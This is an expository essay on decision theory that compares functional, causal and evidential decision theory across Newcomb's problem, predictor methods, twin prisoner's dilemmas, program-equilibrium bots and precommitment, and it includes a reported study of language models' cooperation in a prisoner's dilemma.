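A comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) raises a good question about one such comparison, in which an employer must decide whether to hire an applicant who might steal. If the applicant can decide to follow FDT before the employer chooses, that decision binds him not to steal, and it works by ordinary causation. The commenter asks why the example allows this way of binding oneself and no others. A causalist who could bind herself by other means would also get the job, so a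 fair comparison must give both agents the same opportunities to prepare. If nobody can prepare, FDT still has an advantage, but only for someone who already followed it.

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal that eventually rejected it, and he published many of his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One is a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. He imagines that he is deciding whether to have children, is sure they would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a causalist with the same father has none and is happy.

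*Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) objects that the two agents face different problems, because only one of them shares a decision theory with the father. It amends the case so that the father always followed the same procedure as his child. If a happy life is worth $1,000,000, a miserable one is worth $100,000, and the father's choice matches the child's with probability 0.99, then having children is worth $99,000 and not having them is worth $10,000. A causalist would probably never have been born. The amendment makes the comparison more even, but the person deciding has already been born, and it is odd for her to give up a happy life to make her own existence more likely. The question of whether she should still care about that likelihood also arises in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent.

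### Supposing something impossible

A follower of FDT who supposes that she takes both boxes may be supposing something impossible, whereas a causalist is usually supposing something that could have happened. The FDT follower's decision function has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", then "the function outputs both boxes" is mathematically false, like "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159".

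Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They would have liked to use an operation that takes any logical claim, true or false, and works out what the world would be like if it were true, but they don't know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as given. Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for arrows that start at the output of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

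They consider one way out, which is to ask "What if I used a different function?" Ruth could have used a different function, but the Predictor modelled the one she actually uses. For the forecast to change with her choice, she would have to imagine the Predictor forecasting as if her actual function gave a different output, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

Schwarz explains that the problem is hard because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do make impossible suppositions, for instance when they assume that there is a largest prime to prove that there isn't, but they then accept whatever follows. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill has a similar worry. When he tries to imagine a world in which a truth of arithmetic is false, he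 gets one with completely different laws of nature and no atoms, which doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people seem able to reason from logically impossible suppositions. Mathematicians, for example, reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This is true, but nobody knows whether the conjecture is false, so the example shows only that we can reason sensibly about logical claims we are unsure of. Following FDT requires more, because someone who has worked out that she will one-box has to suppose something she knows is impossible when she considers two-boxing.

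They also argue that causalists are no better off. If the world is deterministic, Ruth can physically perform only one act, so a causalist who considers both is also supposing something that can't happen. The comparison helps a little, but taking both boxes would contradict only the past and the laws of nature, not logic, and methods like Pearl's handle such suppositions fairly well. Demski thinks causalists will eventually need an account of logically impossible suppositions too, because physics is ultimately mathematics, though he expects few of them to agree. He also concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it.

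Schwarz also worries about what else changes when Ruth supposes that FDT has a different output for Newcomb's problem. She may not be able to assume that its recommendation in an unrelated problem stays the same. If she can't, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. Whether she can depends on which arrows the graph contains, which the formula doesn't specify.

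Schwarz suggests that Ruth could more simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes here. That could easily be true, and on that supposition a good Predictor would have filled the box. This might be enough for Newcomb's problem, and he can't see why FDT uses an impossible supposition instead. A theory built this way would need to specify what happens to her twin, who is a different agent. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* more ambitiously tries to make sense of the impossible suppositions directly. It proposes that FDT may need them only in a range of cases narrow enough for the approach to succeed, and acknowledges that this is speculative.

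Someone who wants to one-box only when the Predictor simulates her may not need FDT. Neal argues that CDT already recommends one-boxing in that case, because she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

### Whether the revised probabilities make sense

Schwarz doubts that a method for making these suppositions, if someone found one, would leave the agent with coherent probabilities. A classical probability function must give probability 1 to every logical consequence of the claims to which it gives probability 1. Suppose that the decision function in fact outputs "one box" and that Ruth supposes it outputs "both boxes". She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But the truths of basic arithmetic entail that the decision function outputs "one box". So, under her supposition, she is certain both of those truths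 and of something that contradicts them.

This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim the support of a *representation theorem* that James Joyce proved for CDT in 1999. Such theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something, and that when she supposes an act, she becomes certain of performing it. Schwarz points out that FDT can violate the second assumption too. If FDT recommended refusing to pay blackmailers, an agent who followed it would probably never receive a demand, so she would never refuse one.

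The calculation for Newcomb's problem avoids the first difficulty because none of the six nodes is a fact of arithmetic that fixes the function's output. Ruth's probabilities for those nodes are coherent, but only because the graph leaves out the facts that would conflict with her supposition, and FDT has no rule about what to leave out.

Demski thinks there has been real progress on this problem. A method called logical induction gives probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved, and it keeps many of the useful properties of ordinary probabilities. He acknowledges that it hasn't yet produced the suppositions that FDT needs, only something closer to EDT, in which the agent treats the output of her function as evidence.

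### Which processes compute the same function

FDT also needs it to be a fact that the Predictor's model computes the same function as Ruth. MacAskill argues that there is no such fact. He considers a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and none where ours does, but is otherwise identical. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign machine computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If it marks positive numbers there, the two machines compute the same thing but display it differently. The circuits are the same on both interpretations, so he concludes that which algorithm a machine is running depends on how we interpret its symbols. If he is right, FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation of the Predictor's model and two-boxing on another.

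*Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that subjunctive dependence is about functions. Two sorting programs can use different algorithms and still compute the same function. The calculators compute different functions, since ours turns "2 + 2" into "4" and the foreign one turns it into "−4". But the foreign calculator has to work out the ordinary sum first, so both displays depend on that sum. A commenter asks why we couldn't equally say that our calculator works out the negative answer and then removes the sign. Either way, the two displays depend on a common calculation, which is all FDT requires. Likewise, a Predictor that wrote "2" for one-boxing and "1" for two-boxing would still be modelling Ruth.

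MacAskill has a harder version of the objection. On most accounts, a physical system computes something if its states can be matched up with the steps of the computation. With enough freedom in the matching, a great many systems compute a great many things. Part of the American economy might happen to match Ruth's decision function. Ruth would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

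Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one. He thinks we also need facts about what a system computes for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. That would give us a reason to look for an account, but wouldn't supply one. Levinstein and Soares also leave the matter for later work. They say a complete version of FDT needs a way to measure how similar two algorithms are, because a real Predictor's model is at best a close approximation of Ruth.

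### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill's last objection to subjunctive dependence is that it makes the right choice depend on tiny details. Suppose some physical condition, such as a lesion, makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. There is no Predictor, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose instead that another agent notices the condition, sees that it will make you one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill asks why, if FDT now recommends one-boxing, it should matter so much that the influence passes through an agent. He also imagines a long series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more complicated and more like a Predictor. Somewhere in the series, one small physical change must switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

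In response to the first example, *Defending Functional Decision Theory* denies that FDT's advice depends on whether an agent is involved. Someone who only checks for a lesion isn't computing Ruth's decision function, so FDT recommends two-boxing whether or not that person is involved. In response to the second, the post points out that small changes can reverse the advice of any theory that uses expected value. An evidentialist switches from one box to two when the Predictor's accuracy falls from just above 0.5005 to just below. Demski makes the same point about EDT and CDT.

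That comparison leaves out how much is at stake when the advice changes. For an evidentialist, one-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected value at an accuracy of 0.5005, so her choice there hardly matters. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, FDT's advice changes much more abruptly. With a 99% accurate Predictor, one-boxing is $979,000 better if the dependence holds and $1,000 worse if it doesn't.

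Two things could soften the jump. An agent is rarely certain how the Predictor works. Let c be Ruth's credence that the forecast depends on her function, and suppose that otherwise it doesn't depend on her choice in any way that FDT counts. Supposing "one box" instead of "both boxes" then makes the opaque box 0.98c more likely to be full, and one-boxing is better when

0.98c > 0.001, or c > 0.00102.

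As her credence falls, the advantage of one-boxing shrinks gradually to zero, at which point the advice changes. She should one-box even if she is 99% confident that MacAskill's objections apply to her Predictor. But an agent who knew exactly how the process worked would still face the jump.

The other possibility is that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between the forecast and the choice, and a graph can represent this with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The advice would then change gradually along MacAskill's series. Applying this requires knowing how much a crude process depends on Ruth's function when it tracks only some of her reasons, and the theory has no method for working that out.

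## How the predictor's method changes what a choice reveals

The usual description of Newcomb's problem leaves out how the Predictor makes its forecast. It could sort people into groups, in which case it may know nothing about how the chooser reasons. It could also simulate the chooser's brain, and may then reproduce every step of her deliberation. Neal thinks philosophers have disagreed for 57 years largely because they argue about the problem without picturing how anyone could make the forecast. He describes in detail how a Predictor could use statistics or a simulation, and recommends one-boxing only if it simulates the chooser.

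### Predicting from group statistics

Neal's statistical Predictor could work with existing technology. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are, how large their brains are and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it has data on how often people in each group take one box. Groups differ at least a little in almost everything, so it would be surprising if they all one-boxed at the same rate.

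Suppose 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% one-box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% do. If the Predictor always forecasts what most of a person's group does, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the best it can do is forecast one-boxing for everyone in B and a random 13.9% of A, which makes it right about 77.0% of each. In another of Neal's examples, with three groups, the best figure is 70.7%. Neal made up the rates in both examples, but the resulting accuracies are far above the 50.05% above which EDT recommends one-boxing. At 77% accuracy, one-boxing has an evidential value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

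To measure the real rates, the Predictor would have to deceive some people. People may not do with real money what they say they would do in a survey, so the Predictor has to put a sample of them in front of real boxes and convince them that it already has a certain accuracy. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on new people, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. There is a little evidence that this could work. Shafir and Tversky's 40 participants had answered dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas before they reached the boxes. A simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the rule was tested on the same 40 people it was derived from.

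It is harder to make sure that Ruth's choice gives her any evidence about the box. If she already knows which group she is in and what the Predictor forecasts for that group, her choice adds none. Neal argues that Viger, Hefer and Viger missed this in a story they published in 2019 in support of one-boxing. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, while the previous contestant has a million. But nearly all her fellow students favour two boxes, so she could have worked out before she chose that the opaque box was empty. An evidentialist in her position should have taken both boxes too.

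Ruth's choice is still informative if the groups depend on something she doesn't know about herself, such as a gene variant. It can also be informative if she knows her group but not how its members choose, although she may then have to change her confidence in the Predictor. In one of Neal's calculations, the Predictor is 70% accurate overall, but a person who knows she belongs to the smaller of two groups, with 20% of the population, should give the forecast about her only a 63.1% chance of being right. Ruth may also know things that the Predictor doesn't. If she thinks of an argument for two-boxing that seems new to her, she may doubt that anyone foresaw it. Neal admits that nobody can rule this out for real participants, but he needs only a scenario that we can imagine without fantastic elements, so that there is no excuse for refusing to say which choice is right.

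### One forecast for everyone

Neal also describes an "impersonal" version to make the causal structure easier to see. In this version, the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It estimates what share of a population would one-box. If the share is more than half, it fills everyone's opaque box, and if less than half, it fills nobody's.

Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and Ruth is one of them. She has good evidence that either 80% of them would one-box or 20% would, and she thinks the two equally likely. She also thinks she is a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that most people in the city would do the same is

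(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, there is a 0.8 probability that most people would take both. So one-boxing has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing has one of $201,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both.

Neal thinks one-boxers can't appeal to their wealth here. Everyone in Toronto finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers. But an evidentialist can revive the argument by comparing cities. If half the cities are 80% one-boxers and half are 20% one-boxers, most one-boxers live where the boxes are full and most two-boxers live where they are empty. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal notices the same effect when he discusses groups of prisoners, and answers that people have no control over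 which group they belong to. That is the usual causalist reply, and an evidentialist who didn't accept it before won't accept it here. Still, the impersonal version makes one-boxing look less like a way of getting the money, because Ruth's box is full or empty depending on what some strangers did.

### A common cause that nobody can identify

Neal's argument for two-boxing starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke. Evidentialists can agree too, because your craving is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more. Neal therefore changes the case so that everybody wants to smoke, and the craving no longer indicates who has the lesion. Everybody also knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. The lesion causes cancer, and it also makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that favors smoking. Your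 decision is then the first sign that you have the lesion, so under EDT you should abstain. Neal would still smoke, because abstaining gives up a pleasure and does nothing about the lesion.

Ahmed argues that a lesion couldn't work like this. If it makes people smoke, it must also do so among people who have never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation.

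Neal then imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, food, the books they have read and many other ways. A Predictor there is right 80% of the time, and you don't know whether it uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Some common cause must link your choice to the choices of the people it has studied. Neal says that if you knew what the cause was and how it worked, it would be clear that you should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible cause, you should also take both when you don't know which one is at work. He suspects that people are tempted to one-box because there are too many possible causes to picture, whereas there are only two possibilities for the lesion.

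Evidentialists reject the last step. John Pollock had told a similar story in 2010, in which the Predictor relies on a gene and you can pay $500 to find out which variant you have. You would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so Pollock thought you should keep the $500 and take both boxes now. Ahmed answered that the test changes the problem, because your act is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it. Neal thinks paying to learn about the lesion would be clearly irrational and that the same is true of the gene. Neal's examples are a problem for anyone who would smoke in his altered lesion case but one-box in the town, since it is hard to say how the two cases differ. They are much less of a problem for an evidentialist who is prepared to abstain from smoking once the craving is gone.

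### The Scots and the English

Functional decision theory (FDT) was supposed to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without recommending that anyone give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the Predictor knows only which you are. Or suppose it has painted the transparent box green because it knows that green is your favourite colour and that you will find the box hard to leave behind. Neither Predictor runs anything like your decision procedure. So FDT would most naturally treat the match between forecast and choice as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem, and recommend taking both boxes.

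Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the Predictor builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. A nationality isn't a representation of how someone decides. Demski suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing when the prediction is based on nationality. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since people who felt drawn to one-boxing never asked whether the Predictor was simulating them. He is probably right, but a supporter of FDT could say that the theory explains when that feeling is a good guide, and that it isn't one here.

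The example also depends on what the chooser knows. If Ruth knows that she is Scottish, that the Predictor considers nothing else, and that it forecasts one-boxing for Scots, she is in the same position as the philosophy student. Her choice tells her nothing new, so EDT, CDT and FDT all seem to recommend both boxes. EDT recommends one box only if she doesn't know one of these facts, for example if she doesn't know what Scots tend to do.

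FDT might still recommend one-boxing, because the Predictor learned about Scots by watching some of them choose. If any of them had the same decision function as Ruth, then supposing a different output for her function means supposing that they chose differently too. Say the Predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of earlier Scots who one-boxed, and 1% of those earlier Scots shared Ruth's function. Supposing that her function outputs "one box" instead of "both boxes" then raises the probability that her box is full by 0.01. That increase is worth $10,000, ten times what is in the transparent box, so FDT recommends one-boxing even though the Predictor never modelled Ruth. However, this requires that some of the earlier Scots computed her function, and FDT doesn't yet include a method for telling whether they did.

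### A chooser who may be a simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could ever make a Predictor 99.99% accurate. A person's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to her or her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee that, the Predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room she is sitting in, which is far beyond present technology. Quantum mechanics also rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a rougher one would be good enough.

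Suppose that it would be. Ruth is looking at two boxes, and she knows how the Predictor works. She might be the flesh-and-blood Ruth on Wednesday, or she might be the simulation that the Predictor runs on Tuesday before it fills the opaque box. If she is the simulation, her choice will cause the Predictor to put the million in or leave it out. The real Ruth ends up with the following amounts:

| | Ruth is real, and the simulation took one box | Ruth is real, and the simulation took both | Ruth is simulated, and the real Ruth will take one box | Ruth is simulated, and the real Ruth will take both |
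| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ruth takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing gains $1,000 if she is real, and one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, so neither dominates. If she thinks the two equally likely, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

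CDT therefore recommends one-boxing however accurate the Predictor is, because the advantage of one-boxing doesn't depend on what the other Ruth does. A causalist should one-box if she thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that she is the simulation, which is far less than even odds. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R, and so does FDT.

CDT's advice depends on two assumptions that Neal states. One is a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that works in the right way has experiences, whatever it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of Ruth would then be conscious, and its experience would feel just like hers. If simulations aren't conscious, Ruth can be sure she is the real one, because she knows she is conscious. Neal thinks a causalist should then take both boxes, as with a statistical Predictor.

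The other assumption is that the simulated Ruth wants the real Ruth to have the money. She can't spend it herself, and she will probably stop existing soon after she chooses. If she doesn't care what the real Ruth gets, only the possibility that she is real matters to her decision, and CDT goes back to recommending both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since her thoughts are nearly identical to the real Ruth's and she doesn't know which of them she is. He even doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in that narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. But many people care about their own future because it will continue their present life, and the real Ruth's future won't continue the simulation's life.

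One might also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since a simulated chooser deliberates before the Predictor has filled the box. Neal replies that in that case a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is impossible. He concludes that, either way, our inclination to one-box when the Predictor is almost never wrong doesn't support EDT over CDT. But this conclusion relies on his claim that only a conscious simulation could be so accurate. A Predictor might instead work through Ruth's reasons on paper, as a good chess player works through an opponent's options, without creating a conscious being who could wonder whether she was real. Against that Predictor, CDT would recommend taking both boxes and FDT would recommend taking only one.

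### Several unreliable simulations

A Predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them and go with the majority. Neal shows that the best policy may then be to randomize. Suppose that the real Ruth and each simulated Ruth take one box with probability p, and that their random choices are independent. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

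and the real Ruth's expected winnings are

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

Ruth's expected winnings are highest at p ≈ 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. They are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one box. She gains because the real Ruth keeps the extra $1,000 whenever she takes both boxes, but if only one of the three simulations does so, the other two outvote it and the box is still full. With only one simulation, no others can outvote it, and always taking one box is best.

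Ruth would choose the same probability while deliberating, without an outside observer. She has a one in four chance of being the real Ruth, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She has a three in four chance of being a simulation, in which case one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the other two simulations disagree. At p ≈ 0.999833 the expected cost and the expected gain are both $250, so she has no reason to regret either result. The benefit is only eight cents, but the real and simulated choosers do better here if they sometimes differ. Neal uses this against a common argument for one-boxing, which treats them as one person who must always do the same thing.

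### A choice that only a simulation could predict

Neal uses the difference between the two methods to answer a case that Ahmed has used against CDT. The opaque box contains $100 if the Predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if not, and the other box is always empty. After choosing, you must bet on the forecast. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. The four possible plans pay as follows:

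| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the Predictor is more than 75% accurate, a causalist will bet "right" once she has taken her box or boxes. But each plan that ends in "right" pays $50 less than one of the plans that end in "wrong", whatever the forecast was. Ahmed concludes that causalists can't criticize one-boxers for passing up a sure gain, because causalists do it too.

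Neal doubts that a Predictor using group statistics could create this situation. A causalist who compares whole plans will rule out the two that end in "right" and then be unable to settle on either of the others. As she leans towards taking both boxes, she comes to expect that the Predictor foresaw it, which makes taking one look better, and the reverse happens as she leans towards taking one. Her final choice may depend on when she last fidgeted in her chair, and no statistics about people like her will reveal that, though a simulation might. But if the Predictor simulates her, she may be the simulation, and then CDT can recommend taking one box and betting "right", which is worth nearly $125 and still looks best once she has decided on it. EDT recommends the same plan. Neal's reply works against this case, but it doesn't help with offers such as the two $1 boxes, where the seller can profit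 with accuracy only slightly better than chance.

### Twins and other prisoners

Ruth's choice can also be informative because someone else decides the same way. This happens in what Yudkowsky and Soares call the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, a game between two people who reason identically.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | You get $1,000,000, twin gets $1,000,000 | You get $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
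| You defect | You get $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | You get $1,000, twin gets $1,000 |

Causalists defect here and followers of FDT cooperate. EDT also recommends cooperating, because it would be very good news about your twin.

Lewis argued in 1979 that the twins' game is a Newcomb problem. In both cases, you can take an extra $1,000 or leave it, and you also get a million if something outside your influence has gone a certain way. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor must have forecast that you would leave the thousand, and in the twins' game, your twin must leave hers. Her choice can serve as a forecast of yours, because watching a copy of someone is about the best way there is to predict what that person will do. It doesn't matter that she isn't trying to predict anything, or that she chooses at the same time as you.

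Lewis didn't require exact twins either. Let R₁ be the probability that the other person cooperates if you cooperate, and R₂ the probability that she defects if you defect. EDT recommends cooperating whenever the average of R₁ and R₂ is above 0.5005. Neal wonders whether people who call themselves evidentialists would always follow this recommendation. If R₁ is 0.2 and R₂ is 0.9, the average is 0.55, and in the corresponding Newcomb problem they would have to give up $1,000 and take only an opaque box that they think is 80% likely to be empty. EDT would still recommend this because the expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

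Neal disagrees with Lewis mainly about what the other prisoner's choice predicts. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last minute, each discovers that she can replace that payment with $1,000 to herself. Sue's choice may be some guide to Alice's, but it is just as good a guide to what any other embezzler of the same type would do, and nobody has predicted what Alice in particular will do. So Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to his impersonal problem, where he finds two-boxing easier to defend. He grants that EDT will usually recommend cooperating. In one calculation, it does so as long as Alice knows no more about embezzlers than she would from watching just under 1,000 of them choose, with half cooperating and half defecting. But if embezzlers pair up at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000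 poorer on average than those who defect.

This describes two strangers from the same population well. It fits the twins less well, because a person who shares all of Alice's reasoning is not an equally good guide to every embezzler. Neal's argument about simulations doesn't help the twins either. The simulated Ruth can help the real Ruth by taking one box, but if Alice cooperates, the million goes to Sue. Alice would have no selfish reason to cooperate even if she couldn't tell which of the two she was. On CDT, then, selfish twins each leave with $1,000. Neal attributes our discomfort with this to moral feelings about people who care only for themselves.

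Neal extends the argument to voting in a referendum that passes if more than half of everyone eligible votes yes. If your own vote won't tip the result, voting is like one-boxing in the impersonal problem, because you give something up and your choice is a good sign of what similar people will do. He then describes a conscientious voter for whom EDT's advice looks odd. She supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservative, and she takes her own decision as a sign of how many of them will turn out. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because her voting would be bad news for her candidate. Under CDT, she should probably stay at home too, but only because one vote is unlikely to matter and voting takes time.

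### Programs that read each other's code

Twins have to infer that they reason alike. Computer programs can check. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the text of the other one and then cooperates or defects. A very simple program is enough to make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma:

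1. Compare the other program's text with your own.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets $1,000,000. If one of them submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1,000. So neither has a reason to switch. The text that a player submits causes the other program to cooperate or defect, so a causalist who expects her opponent to submit this program should submit it too, without relying on evidential reasoning.

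Cooperation based on matching text is fragile, because one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and several co-authors, including Yudkowsky, described programs that use proofs instead. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, both find the proof they are searching for, even though each one's act depends on what can be proved about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a standard proof system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Here, P is the claim that both FairBots cooperate.

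1. Suppose that P is provable. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other one cooperates.
2. Each FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 can itself be turned into a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. So both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need the same source code, or even the same programming language. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the proof system proves only truths. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which a selfish player might regard as a waste of $1,000. Bárász and his co-authors therefore designed a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

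### Language models and similar partners

Two language models can't usually read each other's code, but they may have been trained on much the same data or even be the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero by 100%. In their written reasoning, some models used the similarity score as the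 probability that the other player would make the same choice and calculated expected value from it, much as an evidentialist would. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whom it couldn't influence.

It is less clear that the models were responding to real similarity. Three of them sometimes cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and in a later experiment Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues also mention tests that put Newcomb-like questions to language models. Oesterheld and others found in 2025 that more capable models expressed views more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic reported the same pattern in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

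## Committing to one-boxing before the prediction

The Predictor has to finish collecting its information at some point, whether it uses statistics, a brain scan or a simulation. Suppose Ruth hears about the game before then. Almost everyone, including causalists, agrees that if she can bind herself to one-boxing at that stage, she should. Binding herself changes what the Predictor will find when it examines her, so it helps cause the Predictor to put the million in the box.

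Many one-boxers seem to have such a commitment in mind. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidentialists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million is in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning would also support one-boxing if both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. So their argument has to be judged separately from EDT.

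### Two stages

The philosopher Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. The first ends once the Predictor has all the information it will use. In Ruth's case, that is when Monday's examination ends. If she commits to one-boxing on Monday night, she is too late to affect the prediction, even though the Predictor won't fill the box until Tuesday.

Burgess recommends committing to one box in the first stage and taking both boxes in the second. He thinks the choice and the prediction have a common cause, such as the state of the player's brain at some time before the second stage, and that she can still influence that state in the first stage. He accepts the causalist's point about the second stage but thinks it matters little in practice, because nearly all the money depends on what she did earlier. "The riches are reserved for those who are prepared", he writes. On his view,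 Ruth should commit to one box if she hears about the game on Sunday. If she first hears about it on Wednesday, she should take both boxes, as any other two-boxer would advise.

J. L. Mackie suggested in 1977 that a character that fools the Predictor would be even better to have than a one-boxer's, if it were possible. Such a person would look like a one-boxer, and might even start out intending to take one box, but would change her mind at the last minute, take both boxes, and leave with $1,001,000. Some of Gardner's readers hoped to do this, but someone who plans to change her mind, or is prone to, differs from a real one-boxer in a way that a good examination can detect. If many people could fool the Predictor, it wouldn't have such a good record.

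The plan to fool the Predictor would also have to be almost certain to work. If Ruth's chance of fooling it is s, trying earns her $1,000 + $1,000,000s on average. Binding herself to one-box earns her $990,000 on average if the Predictor is 99% accurate. She should try to fool it only if s is above 0.989, but a 99% accurate Predictor makes a mistake only about one time in a hundred.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

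Two-boxers can accept all of this. They disagree with one-boxers about whether it is rational to act on a disposition because it was rational to acquire it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post, disputes this inference and quotes someone who had come to accept it. He used to think Newcomb's problem showed that being irrational is sometimes beneficial, but changed his mind when he decided he should have been asking which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, instead of which decision does.

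Gibbard and Harper thought that an agent who gets the chance before the prediction should make herself a one-boxer, with a disposition stable enough that she will actually take one box. But they also thought that a Predictor who pays one-boxers is rewarding irrationality. Lewis called such irrationality "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the later act causes the payment. On this view, Ruth has an excellent reason on Sunday to make sure that she acts irrationally on Wednesday.

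This isn't a contradiction if one applies CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, as MacAskill does in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill doesn't like to call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act that comes from it is irrational, so no single thing is both.

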